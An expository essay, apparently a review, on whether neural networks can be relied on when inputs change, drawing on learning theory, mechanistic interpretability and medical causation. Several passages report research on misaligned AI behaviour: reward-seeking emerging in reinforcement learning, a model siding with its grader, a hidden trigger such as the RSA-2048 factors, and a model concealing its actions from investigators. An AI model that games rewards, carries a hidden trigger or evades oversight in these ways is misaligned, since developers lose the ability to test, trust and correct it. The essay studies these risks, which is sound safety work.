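The guarantee covers the average reward of the compressed model on new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. It does not cover the teacher, any individual prompt, or behaviour that the reward does not measure. It also requires the original model to be independent of the training prompts, so it does not follow if those prompts appeared in the model's earlier training data. Zhu and colleagues also consider prompts from another source. If they have scored examples from that source that played no part in choosing the update, they are in effect running a new held-out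 test, so the compression penalty disappears and only a term from Hoeffding's inequality remains.

Bounds for whole language models are looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the count of parameters with a count of the features that a model's activations use. For Google's Gemma-2B, its upper bound on the average loss is 13.60 bits, compared with a measured loss of 6.43 bits and 17.97 bits for random guessing. For GPT-2 Small, the bound was 14.84 bits with 200,000 calibration samples, slightly better than the 15.62 bits for guessing. With 32,000 samples, it rose to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing.

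Another approach is to keep the parameters fixed and apply the bound to the choice of prompt. This bound can also be vacuous when examples are scarce. A prompt of twenty tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 312 bits to specify, and with 100 examples the compression formula gives a bound of 1.05, which is vacuous because it exceeds 1. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* therefore uses priors that carry more information about which prompts are likely to work.

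A held-out test would give a user nearly everything that these results do. Compression bounds are more valuable as explanations, because they show that a network which fits its data and compresses well must also do well on average on new examples from the same source. But both rules in the bracket task have short descriptions, so a network that follows either one could get an excellent bound, and the developer would still not know whether it accepts "))((".

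### Why training might prefer simple solutions

To predict the answer for "))((", a theory has to identify which solution training will select among those that fit the data. Most proposals rely on a simplicity bias, and Skalse describes one way it could arise. Many different settings of a network's parameters produce the same function, and simple functions have exponentially more settings than complex ones. Skalse argues that training behaves roughly like a random choice among the settings that fit the data, so it will probably find a simple function. If each extra bit of complexity halved the number of settings, training would select a function about a thousand times as often as one 10 bits more complex.

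Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives a more detailed account. It models learning as Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution over parameter settings and shifts probability towards those that predict the data well. It measures the complexity of a solution by its local learning coefficient, λ. The nearby settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's own loss occupy a volume that shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε shrinks, so halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ. λ is low for a solution in a broad, flat valley of the loss and high for one that needs many parameters to be set precisely. In a classical statistical model, where each of d parameters has its own effect, λ is d/2.

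Suppose training could end in either of two regions, one around a simple solution and one around a solution that is more accurate but more complex. Let a be the difference in their average loss and b the difference in λ. To leading order, after n examples:

ln(probability of simple region / probability of accurate region) ≈ b ln n − a n

The advantage of accuracy grows with n, so it eventually outweighs the advantage of simplicity, which grows only with ln n. The switch comes when n / ln n = b/a. With a loss gap of 0.01 and a complexity gap of 10, this ratio is 1,000 and the switch comes at about 9,100 examples. At 1,000 examples the formula gives about 59, which favours the simple solution by more than 10²⁵ to one. At 20,000 it gives about −101, which favours the accurate solution even more strongly.

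In the bracket task, a loss gap of 0.01 could arise if one training string in a hundred was like "))((" and each such string gave the counting rule one extra unit of loss. If the complexity gap was 10 in the counting rule's favour, the learner would switch to the nesting rule only after about 9,100 training strings, about 91 of them like "))((". If the training set has no such strings, the loss gap is zero and the formula reduces to b ln n. More data from the same source would then only strengthen the bias towards the simpler counting rule.

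Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn of a difficulty for AI alignment, the problem of ensuring that an AI system tries to do what people want. Even if the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, a network trained on a finite amount of data may learn a simpler behaviour that only approximates it. They admit that most results in the theory concern Bayesian inference, whereas developers train networks by adjusting the parameters step by step to reduce the loss. This process does not necessarily find the parameters that are most probable in the Bayesian sense.

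They cite some evidence that the two processes behave alike. Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to do linear regression from examples in their input, a task that a network can solve by a general method or by memorising. During training, the networks first approached the general solution, which had the lower estimated λ, and later moved to the memorising solution. This is the order we would expect from the theory, but the evidence comes from a single, highly simplified task.

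Li and colleagues trained 270 networks on a bracket task, and the networks learned different rules despite near-perfect scores. This result is harder to reconcile with the formula. If one rule had an advantage of 10²⁵ to one, nearly all the networks should have learned it. The complexity gap may be much smaller for these rules, it may change with the network's settings, or ordinary training may differ from Bayesian inference in ways that affect which rule a network learns.

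### Simple for which learner?

Skalse argues that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalise, because its theorems also apply to learners that generalise badly. He describes a learner whose 15 parameters determine the coefficients of a fourth-degree polynomial. If its only training point is x = 1, y = 1, then x² and x⁴ both fit. Most people would find x² more plausible, but Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lower λ, because more of the parameters around it can change without altering the function. The learner would then favour the function that looks more complex. In Skalse's view, the theory shows only that a learner will do well relative to its own inductive bias, which may not suit the problems it is given.

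Daniel Murfet, one of Pepin Lehalleur's co-authors, replied under the post. He was not sure which function has the lower λ in this example, but he agreed that someone could construct a learner of the kind Skalse had in mind. He argued that λ is meant to measure how difficult it is for a given learner to refine an almost correct solution, which depends on the learner, and not how complex a function is in itself.

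Murfet also thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a learner with more parameters than it needs can generalise at all, but he agreed with Skalse that it does not yet explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. The theory gives a formula for the expected error after n examples, L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is roughly the loss and ν is a further quantity called the singular fluctuation. Explaining why L₀, λ and ν are all low for neural networks would solve the remaining problem.

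Skalse accepted that this reduction is not trivial, called the polynomial example pathological, and said that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. Another commenter doubted that ordinary training resembles random sampling, an assumption Skalse had been willing to grant. Small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) sometimes memorise the answers, and the commenter thinks nobody can explain this without distinguishing ordinary training from random sampling.

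Skalse and Murfet end the exchange with little technical disagreement. Both accept that what counts as simple depends on the learner, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to rely on a simplicity bias. A fully connected network, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, generalises very differently from a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. Skalse thinks the training algorithm usually matters less than the architecture. Nobody has established exactly which measure of complexity either kind of network favours. For fully connected networks, Skalse suggests something close to the size of the smallest logic circuit that computes the function.

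A developer therefore can't infer that a bracket network follows the counting rule just because the rule looks simple on paper. They would need to know which rule is simpler for a network with that design and those settings, and have a reason to think that the simpler rule gives the right answers. Skalse calls the premise that real problems tend to have simple solutions "an assumption about the real world", and says that mathematics cannot establish it. Skalse also mostly uses "generalisation" to mean a low test error, so even a complete explanation of generalisation in this sense might not extend to changed conditions.

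### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect theorists to overcome many of these gaps. They call the emerging theory learning mechanics, because it describes how a network moves through the space of possible parameters, as classical mechanics describes how objects move through physical space. They point out that researchers know the network's design, the data, the loss and the rule for updating the parameters, and can record every value at every step. Training is still hard to explain because these ingredients interact in complicated ways.

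Researchers can already solve some simplified cases exactly. One is the deep linear network, in which each layer only multiplies and adds. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a result by Saxe and colleagues (2018) that such networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first. The smallest version has two parameters whose product should equal s, the strength of a pattern. If the parameters start equal and their product is a small number w₀, continuous training brings the product to half its target at time

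t = ln(s/w₀ − 1) / 2s

With w₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 2 reaches this point at about t = 1.9, and a pattern of strength 1 at about t = 3.5. If training stops at t = 2.5, the network will have learned about 92% of the strong pattern but only 13% of the weak one. We can make this prediction about what the network will contain without looking inside it.

Simon and colleagues also draw on work much closer to practice. Scaling laws predict how test performance improves as developers add parameters, data and computing power, and other results let developers choose settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one. Calculations become easier in the limit of infinitely wide or deep networks. Different networks tend to develop similar internal representations, which suggests that some details of training may not matter.

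Most of this work aims to predict average behaviour accurately rather than to guarantee worst-case behaviour, and it mainly describes coarse statistics. This is a sensible way to begin a science, and Simon and colleagues compare it with the physics of gases and fluids, which does not follow every particle. But such a theory may leave out which rule a network applies to an unusual input. A scaling law that exactly predicted the bracket network's test loss would give the same value whichever of the two rules the network applied.

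Simon and colleagues want the theory's limits to be stated explicitly, and they expect it to fail in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. They list rigorous foundations for AI safety work as a goal still to be achieved. Their evidence is a better reason to invest in the theory than to rely on an unexamined network now.

### Why traits spread in reinforcement learning

Some researchers studying reinforcement learning have recently tried to predict a model's behaviour as well as its score. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues ask which pressures make some traits more common during this kind of training. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses these pressures as measurable quantities, and they tested it on several training set-ups and models.

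*Physics of RL*, an earlier post on the same question, focuses on reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how its answers will be scored and acts accordingly. The post hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and uses a toy model to explain how this could happen. The basic idea is that a way of reasoning becomes more common if it is correlated with high reward. Suppose a model thinks about its score in one answer out of 1,000, and that the resulting advantage multiplies the odds of such reasoning by e^(0.1t) after t units of training. This reasoning would appear in half the answers after about 69 units. But the model is also getting better at the task without thinking about its score. If that removes the advantage after 30 units, reward-seeking stops growing at about 2% of answers.

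Now suppose the developer trains the model equally on eleven tasks, and half of the effect from each task carries over to every other. The rate rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × (1 + 10 × 0.5) = 0.6, and reward-seeking reaches half the answers in under 12 units. If skill at each task carries over less well, that skill will not catch up in time. The result also depends on how common reward-seeking was at the start, which *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likens to the role of the prior in Bayesian updating.

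The author warns against taking the details of the post's model seriously. The model sorts every answer into reward-seeking or not, simply adds up the effects of different tasks, and assumes that learning to do a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker do it. The author sees little point in developing the mathematics further until experiments confirm some of its features. An experiment on OpenAI's o3 found that later versions sided more with their grader, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

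Correctly predicting that a model will become a reward-seeker may not be enough to predict what it will do. An author's reply to a comment on *Physics of RL* says that a reward-seeker might behave very badly in conditions unlike its training, or perfectly well if it is guided by what a good scorer would want. Anyone who wanted to rely on the model would still have to find out how it reasons about reward.

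### From a tendency to one network

Suppose researchers had a well-confirmed theory which predicted that nine in ten training runs would produce a network that follows the nesting rule. Any single network would still have a one-in-ten chance of following the counting rule. In chemical manufacturing, a known failure rate can be acceptable because the failures are spread over many separate batches. But AI developers often train one network and distribute copies of it. If that network follows the counting rule, every copy will be wrong about "))((".

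A theory of this kind could still help testers decide what to look for. If it predicted the shortcuts that a network reading chest scans was most likely to learn, a hospital could look for cases that expose them. Theory can also help developers change how likely a network is to learn a particular solution, as Wang and Murfet did in the bracket task. They still had to test the finished networks to find out whether this had worked.

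Few of the theorists think a theory of training would be enough on its own. Simon and colleagues expect such a theory to support mechanistic interpretability, and compare the two fields to physics and biology. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that networks with the same loss generalise differently because their internal algorithms and representations differ. In their view, anyone who wants to know what a model will do in new contexts has to study the structure it learned.

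## The view that a causal account of the model is required

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues advise studying the structure that a network has learned. On the strictest view of reliance, this is a requirement, and nobody is entitled to expect a particular network to keep working when its inputs change until someone has a causal account of how it produces its outputs.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mechanistic explanations of neural networks. His *Returning to ARC* (2026) compares networks with other computations whose results surprise people. If simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, someone can eventually explain why, and the explanation roughly predicts the size of the effect. Christiano can observe that the language model GPT-5.6 solves most of the mathematics problems he draws from a simple source,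 but he has to test it to find its success rate because he can't predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He concludes that nobody who relies on a network knows "what changes to the input distribution might cause it to stop working".

Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. A network does well on familiar inputs because they have certain features on which its computation depends.
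2. The network may fail on inputs that lack those features, so anyone who wants to say which changes would make it fail has to know what the features are.
3. Only a mechanistic account of the network can identify them.
4. Nobody has such an account of the networks in wide use.
5. Therefore nobody can say which changes of input would make these networks fail.

In the bracket task, a network that follows the counting rule succeeds in training because every training string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets is also properly nested. Someone who knows that the network only counts can predict, without testing it, that the network will misclassify "))((".

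The conclusion is about what people know. To get from there to a rule about reliance, we need one more premise:

6. People are justified in relying on a network in changed conditions only if someone can say which changes would make it fail.

Christiano does not state this premise, and his forecasts suggest that he would reject it. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He therefore thinks these methods can probably work without a causal account, although developers may apply them badly. He calls ARC's approach a backup plan.

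### The organisation of the whole system

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that nobody can test a system on every input. There are more than a trillion bracket strings of length forty, and a camera can produce far more images than that. Some of the usual explanation methods highlight the features of an input that influenced one output, and others show how the input would have to change for the output to change. Kästner and Crook argue that even a large collection of such explanations will not show how a system will treat a new kind of input. For that, they say, researchers need to know the system's functional organisation, meaning which parts matter and how they work together to produce its behaviour.

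Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this, and highlighting the label as the influential part of the picture doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found neurons (individual units) in the network that responded to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other pictures. Kästner and Crook point out that a similar weakness would be dangerous in an airport weapons scanner.

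By their account, researchers found the mistake before they explained it. The example therefore shows that researchers can use knowledge of a model's internals to predict many other failures from one odd failure, but not that they needed this knowledge to find the first one. Anyone could have found it by testing the model with an apple and a pen.

Kästner and Crook use a study of the image classifier InceptionV1 to show that researchers can work out a network's organisation. Chris Olah and colleagues found a circuit (a group of connected parts that perform some function) that detects curves. It spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. The neurons might have learned only a few particular curved objects, so the researchers tested them on artificial curves and found that the response did not depend on colour or fill. One of the researchers then set the parameters of a new curve detector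 by hand to follow the algorithm they had inferred, and it responded to the same images much as the original did.

This is an impressive account of one part of InceptionV1, but the argument was that safety requires an account of the whole. Kästner and Crook reply that patterns recur within a network and that a fairly abstract description is often enough. But anyone who relies on an abstract description in new conditions is assuming that the details it omits will not start to matter. Kästner and Crook also hope that insights into one model will transfer to others, which would save a great deal of work. However, *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that when researchers identify a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they typically don't know whether GPT-2 Medium has it too, or whether it would appear in a second GPT-2 Small trained from different random starting values.

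### Training stories

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wants developers to say what mechanism they expect before they train a model. A reader's summary, *Notes on "How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?"*, explains his proposal. A training story consists of a training goal, which describes the desired model and says why it would be safe, and a training rationale, which explains why training should produce it. Each has two components. For the bracket network, they might be:

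- Specification: the network follows the nesting rule by keeping a running tally of open brackets.
- Desirability: every network that works this way classifies all strings correctly.
- Constraints: the network has to fit the training strings and its own architecture, and a tally is compatible with both.
- Nudges: a tally is the solution that this kind of training is most likely to find among those that meet the constraints.

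The reader notes that the claim about desirability is demanding because it covers every possible model that fits the specification. The specification also has to be detailed enough to determine how the model generalises. "A network that scores well on brackets" is not detailed enough, since a network that uses the counting rule would also fit that description.

One advantage of a training story is that evidence can show it to be false. In Hubinger's example, a cat classifier was supposed to recognise cats using the same visual shortcuts as people. Researchers now have evidence that such networks use different shortcuts.

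The nudges depend on a theory of training, and Hubinger thinks it is hard to make strong arguments about inductive bias in advance. A developer who relies on the nudges alone has to get everything right before training begins and cannot check afterwards that the intended model emerged. Hubinger therefore suggests inspecting the model during training as well. But training stories do not apply to proposals that try to establish safety without a mechanistic description of the model. They give structure to the demand for a causal account but are not an independent argument for it.

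### Correlation and mechanism in medicine

Philosophers of medicine have a similar dispute about drugs and poisons. According to the Russo–Williamson thesis, which Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007, researchers normally have to establish both a correlation and a mechanism to support a causal claim in medicine. The correlation between the supposed cause and effect must remain after controlling for other factors that could explain it, and the mechanism must link the two and be able to account for the correlation.

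Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, illustrates this with the question of whether mobile phones cause cancer. Two large studies found a correlation between the heaviest phone use and certain cancers. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) nevertheless considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, partly because the evidence for a mechanism was weak. Williamson also discusses a randomised trial from 2001 in which people prayed for patients who had been in hospital several years earlier. The patients in the prayer group had had shorter stays. Hardly anyone concludes that the prayers worked, and Williamson thinks this is because no mechanism that fits with science could have connected them with the patients' recovery.

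The thesis is less demanding than Christiano's argument. Williamson stresses that researchers have to establish that a mechanism exists, not how it works in detail, and that clinical studies alone can sometimes do this. So doctors who accepted aspirin because of good trials did not necessarily violate the thesis. Some computation clearly leads from a neural network's input to its output, but a hospital may reasonably doubt whether its network's diagnosis depends on the tumour or on a mark that one scanner leaves on its images.

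The details of a mechanism matter more when researchers want to extend a result to a new population. The flavouring d-limonene causes cancer in male rats, but IARC did not extend this finding to people, because the damage depends on a protein found only in male rats. For benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in smoke, no human studies had measured both exposure and cancer. IARC still classified it as a cause of cancer in humans, because researchers understood the mechanism in animals and had excellent evidence that people have a similar one. A defender of black-box testing would find the second classification hard to explain.

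### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel examined this kind of inference in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book at length. The central difficulty Steel discusses is the extrapolator's circle. Scientists who want to infer a substance's effects in people from its effects in rats have to know that rats and people are alike in the respects that matter. But if they already knew how the substance acts in people, they would not need the rat study.

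Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out, step by step, the mechanism in the animal. They then compare it with the human mechanism only at the stages where an important difference is likely, and preferably at late stages, since an earlier difference matters only if it has later effects. His example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould that causes cancer in rats but not in mice. Rats, mice and people process it similarly at first, but at the next stage mice neutralise the product very effectively, whereas rats and people do not. Steel concludes that rats are a better guide than mice to the poison's effects on people.

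Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, deny that this escapes the circle. They argue that the studies of human metabolism Steel relies on make the evidence from rodents redundant. They also object that one of the human studies used only blood samples and did not measure whether anyone became ill. These objections conflict, because if the human evidence covered only some stages of the process, it could not show by itself that aflatoxin causes cancer in people, and the evidence from rats was still needed.

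Howick and colleagues make a stronger point when they ask how researchers know that they have compared the right stages. A substance may act through a route that bypasses all of those stages, or another mechanism may cancel the effect. In the early twentieth century, Nikolai Anitschkow showed that dietary cholesterol damages the arteries of rabbits, through a mechanism that people also have. But rats on such a diet did not develop the disease, which suggested that some animals have a second mechanism that counteracts the first. Williamson thinks that Anitschkow's work did not settle the human case, because people might have had a counteracting mechanism too.

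### Testing the premises

Christiano's argument assumes that a network's success has an explanation. He thinks this is very likely, since people have explained nearly every other surprising computation. He is much less sure that anyone can find the explanations in time. He thinks it more likely than not that explaining a behaviour is much harder than finding it through training, and he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

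These odds count against the premise about reliance, which would rule out almost every use of a network outside its test conditions if nobody ever finds the explanations. The premise is more plausible when restricted to uses where a failure would be disastrous, and Kästner and Crook accept that a mechanistic account may be worth the effort only in high-stakes cases.

The claim that only a mechanistic account can identify what a network depends on is too strong. A developer could see from the bracket training set alone that no string in it separates the two rules, and then test the network on "))((".

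Sometimes nobody can produce the input that would trigger a behaviour in testing. In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Filan gives the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored when he wrote the post. An AI system would never see the factors during training but might see them later, and it could be disposed to behave differently when it did. No amount of testing could rule this out, because testers could not supply the factors, but someone who understood the system might still find the disposition. Filan is describing a possibility, not an observed result of ordinary training.

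### Accounts that were incomplete

Acting on partial knowledge of a mechanism can do harm. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, on the theory that fewer extra beats would mean fewer sudden deaths. Howick and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigned 1,827 such patients to one of these drugs or a placebo. The investigators stopped giving the drugs after ten months. Among patients who took either of two of the drugs, 4.5% had died of irregular heartbeats or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% on the placebo. The drugs had activated a harmful mechanism that nobody had suspected.

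Williamson's thesis is consistent with this result, because the thesis requires a correlation as well as a mechanism, and the doctors had established only part of a mechanism. The trial is a good argument against relying on a mechanism alone. Investigators of neural networks should likewise test what an account predicts, even if it seems convincing.

It can also be hard to tell that an account is incomplete. In 2000, IARC lowered its rating of the chemical DEHP as a cause of cancer in humans, because DEHP seemed to cause tumours in rats and mice through a mechanism not relevant to people. By 2011, researchers had found further pathways, some relevant to people, and IARC raised the rating again. Similarly, an investigator who has traced one circuit in a neural network could be missing others that affect how it generalises.

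Kästner and Crook answer part of this objection well by pointing out that researchers know all of a network's parameters and how it was trained, and can perform any experiment on it and measure every effect, which no biologist can do with a human body. Christiano's answer is to aim for an exhaustive account rather than a rough approximation, but he admits that ARC cannot yet produce one for even the simplest networks. His argument therefore supports a standard that nobody has met, and the accounts researchers do have are partial, like those that misled doctors.

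Howick and colleagues still think that knowledge of mechanisms is useful, often as a warning. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and doctors knew that frail elderly people have weaker livers. This incomplete account of the mechanism gave them reason to suspect the danger, although it could not have shown that the drug was safe.

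### The same network with different inputs

A known mechanism may also behave differently in new conditions. Howick and colleagues note that epilepsy drugs can cause seizures and that antidepressants can worsen depression. A network is more regular than a body, and the same parameters process old and new inputs, so an investigator predicting its behaviour on new inputs doesn't have to compare two species. This removes much of the extrapolator's circle, but the new inputs may activate different parts of the network.

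*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) describes distribution shift as a rerouting of the network's computation. It proves that, in the limit of perfect accuracy under a shift, a network must keep each class's circuit unchanged and distinct from those of other classes. A circuit that changes under a shift is therefore a warning sign that the network may generalise poorly.

The warning may be false, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that varying the inputs can lead researchers to structurally different circuits that carry out the same computation. The overlap between circuits also depends on the method used to find them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) measures overlap as the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 parts that share 80 would score 80/120, or about 0.67. Across shifted sets of images,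 the paper's own method found circuits that generally overlapped more than those found by standard methods. The exception was a set of anomalous images called ImageNet-O, where the overlap varied widely between classes under both methods.

A network can also use a familiar circuit and be wrong. A network that follows the counting rule accepts "))((" using the same parts that it uses for "(())". To recognise this as a mistake, an investigator has to know that the string should be rejected. That is a fact about the task, not the network, so some circularity remains. A commenter under Christiano's post makes the broader point that no fact about a model's internals determines what people wanted from it.

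The reply to a related question in the same discussion is that an explanation would help people answer precise questions, such as how likely an investigation of an incident would be to find something badly wrong, but that this would fail if the model hid its actions well enough to survive the investigation. ARC has also considered a more modest use of internal evidence. In an interview with Filan (2023), ARC's Mark Xu discusses detecting unusual mechanisms at work inside a network, in the hope that they will warn of dangerous behaviour.

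### Shaping the training instead

Filan wants developers to use mechanistic understanding to check a finished system, and not to release it if they find that it might cause a catastrophe. A commenter under his post doubts that this will ever be practical. Even people trained in computer science may not understand a laptop mechanistically, although engineers designed it to be understandable. By the commenter's estimate, human effort already accounts for over 99% of the cost of an image classifier that people understand in this way, and a more capable system would be harder to explain.

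The commenter concludes that developers should design training so that dangerous models are unlikely to arise, rather than try to judge an arbitrary network. This is a strong objection to the view that a causal account is required, because someone who controls how a network develops may have good reasons to trust it that an outsider given only the finished network would lack.

Filan responds to a similar suggestion by arguing that such training methods also need transparency. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge their claims, and he thinks the debaters need to be able to tell when an opponent is deceitful. He also doubts that developers can scale systems up gradually and correct problems as they appear, because a small increase in ability might suddenly create a new danger.

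Christiano answers that very capable models may learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the details. In that case, adjusting the training would not produce a model that behaves well when it can avoid being penalised. He wants instead to use explanations to predict what a model would do in situations that developers cannot stage, and then train it on those predictions. Whether developers need a causal account therefore depends partly on how far they can control generalisation by adjusting the training alone, which is an empirical question that neither side has settled.

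## The view that internal signs can predict without explaining

Some researchers think a pattern inside a neural network is worth relying on if it reliably predicts what the network will do on new inputs, even if it plays no part in producing that behaviour. People use barometers in the same way. A falling barometer predicts a storm, although pushing the needle down by hand won't make it rain. Relying on such patterns would spare researchers much of the work that Christiano's programme requires, because a predictive sign is usually easier to find than an explanation.

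### Instrumentalism and realism

The idea has a long history in the philosophy of science. Realists think that the concepts in a successful theory, such as quarks or gravity, refer to real things. Instrumentalists think that science aims to predict observations, and that a concept is justified if it helps do so. Li and colleagues describe their aim as instrumentalist. They describe some networks as representing the nested structure of a bracket string because this description helps them predict the networks' answers, but they don't insist that such a mechanism produces the answers.

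Li and colleagues point out that other sciences often learn from correlations, as when geneticists link red hair to people's response to painkillers. Interventions can mislead too. Editing a gene with CRISPR can activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, so experimenters may unintentionally select cells in which p53 does not respond properly. They see no reason why isolating a mechanism should be easier in a neural network.

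Realists can reply that prediction is not enough. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) discusses an argument by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks about an oracle that predicts every observation correctly without anyone knowing how. They say the oracle would not be a scientific theory, because scientists have to be able to grasp how a theory's predictions arise. On their criterion, scientists who find a theory intelligible can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculations.

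The difference between predicting and explaining matters for deciding when to rely on a sign, as well as for science. A barometer's reading falls when someone carries it up a mountain, even if no storm is coming. A climber would expect this if they knew that the barometer measures air pressure, but not if they knew only that it had always predicted storms.

Chirimuuta also describes a case in which an inaccurate model worked well. For nearly three decades, researchers decoded intended movements from the motor cortex with an algorithm that assumed the neurons' preferred directions were evenly spread. Researchers now think this assumption is false, and it causes obvious errors when they reconstruct past movements from recordings. But when someone uses the decoder in real time, their brain compensates for the decoder's bias. An instrumentalist can count this as a success, though it depended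 on the brain's compensation, which is absent when researchers work from recordings.

### Forecasting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues tested their approach on the bracket task, using transformers with one, two or three layers. Each layer had two or four attention heads, the components that produce a network's attention patterns. Li and colleagues also used three strengths of weight decay, a setting that pushes parameters towards zero. For each of the eighteen combinations, they trained fifteen networks, which differed in their random starting parameters or in the order of their training strings. Each network trained on 200,000 different strings, five times each. They then tested all 270 networks on 1,000 new strings like "))((", for which the two rules give different answers.

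Sixty-six networks accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18 accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket, a rule nobody had planned for. They cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, or they would have scored poorly on them. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the finished networks suppressed it on familiar strings but not on new ones.

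To forecast which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention on familiar strings only. The network gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so they recorded each head's attention from that marker to each bracket. Position j is a violation if o(j) < c(j), meaning that more brackets have closed than opened by then. In "()))", for example, the third and fourth positions are violations. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its attention weights on all the violations from those on all the other positions. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both violations and other positions.

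Only the nesting rule needs this information, so a hierarchical head is a natural sign that a network has learned it. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. The absence of such a head is weaker evidence that a network has not learned the rule, because only 68% of the networks that rejected most of the new strings had one. The one-layer networks had no hierarchical heads, and none learned the nesting rule.

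Li and colleagues also fitted forecasts to 150 networks and tested them on the other 120, repeating this for 50 random splits. They measured success by AUC, here the chance that a forecast ranks a nesting network above a network of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5. Forecasts based on the hierarchical heads scored 0.85, and those based on a set of simpler attention statistics scored 0.88. But forecasts based only on the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay scored 0.95, and none of these requires looking inside the network.

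The internal signs were more useful when the forecaster had seen no other networks with the same depth and weight decay. The forecast based on settings then fell to 0.54, hardly better than guessing, while the hierarchical heads gave 0.73 and the attention statistics 0.75. The internal signs did have predictive power, but forecasts based on them still put about one pair of networks in four in the wrong order.

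### A pattern that works against the rule it predicts

Li and colleagues tested whether the attention patterns caused the behaviour by forcing every head to draw equally on all earlier symbols. This ablation removes any tracking of violations but leaves the rest of the network intact.

The result depended on which type of hierarchical head a network had. A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to violations, the positions that break the nesting rule. A sign-matching head does so only if the last position in the string is a violation, and otherwise gives more weight to the other positions. All the new strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so their last position is never a violation, and a sign-matching head gives more weight to the positions that are not violations.

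Networks with either type of head were more likely to follow the nesting rule. After the ablation, networks with violation-detecting heads accepted more of the new strings, as we would expect if those heads helped enforce the rule, while networks with sign-matching heads rejected more. The sign-matching attention pattern therefore predicted that networks would follow the nesting rule, even though it made them less likely to follow it. Li and colleagues found the same tendency when they ablated one head at a time or replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

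The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of 0.24. An investigator who tested only familiar strings might wrongly conclude that attention hardly mattered for new strings either. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may contain backup components that make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

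The reversal is less damaging to causal analysis than it first appears. Li and colleagues found it when they sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings, where a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations. When they sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, the ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. A forecaster has only the familiar strings, so the heads behind the forecasts probably supported the nesting rule more often than the reversal suggests. Still, the experiment shows that a pattern can predict a rule without helping to carry it out.

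### Forming questions in English

In the second experiment, networks turned English statements into yes/no questions, a task closer to ordinary language. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the correct question is "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A network that has learned to move the main clause's auxiliary verb will get this right, but one that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence will produce "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary always belonged to the main clause, so both rules gave the same questions.

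Li and colleagues analysed 79 transformers with about 19 million parameters each. All scored perfectly on familiar sentences and differed essentially only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training data. Here, the sign was an attention head in one of the first three layers that, just before the question began, gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences.

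Fifty-nine of the networks had such a head. Based on the precision and recall that Li and colleagues report, about 45 of these 59 favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 networks without one. The head is therefore useful evidence that a network favours the rule, but a developer who relied on it alone would be wrong about roughly one in four of the networks that had it. On networks held out from fitting, the AUC was 0.76.

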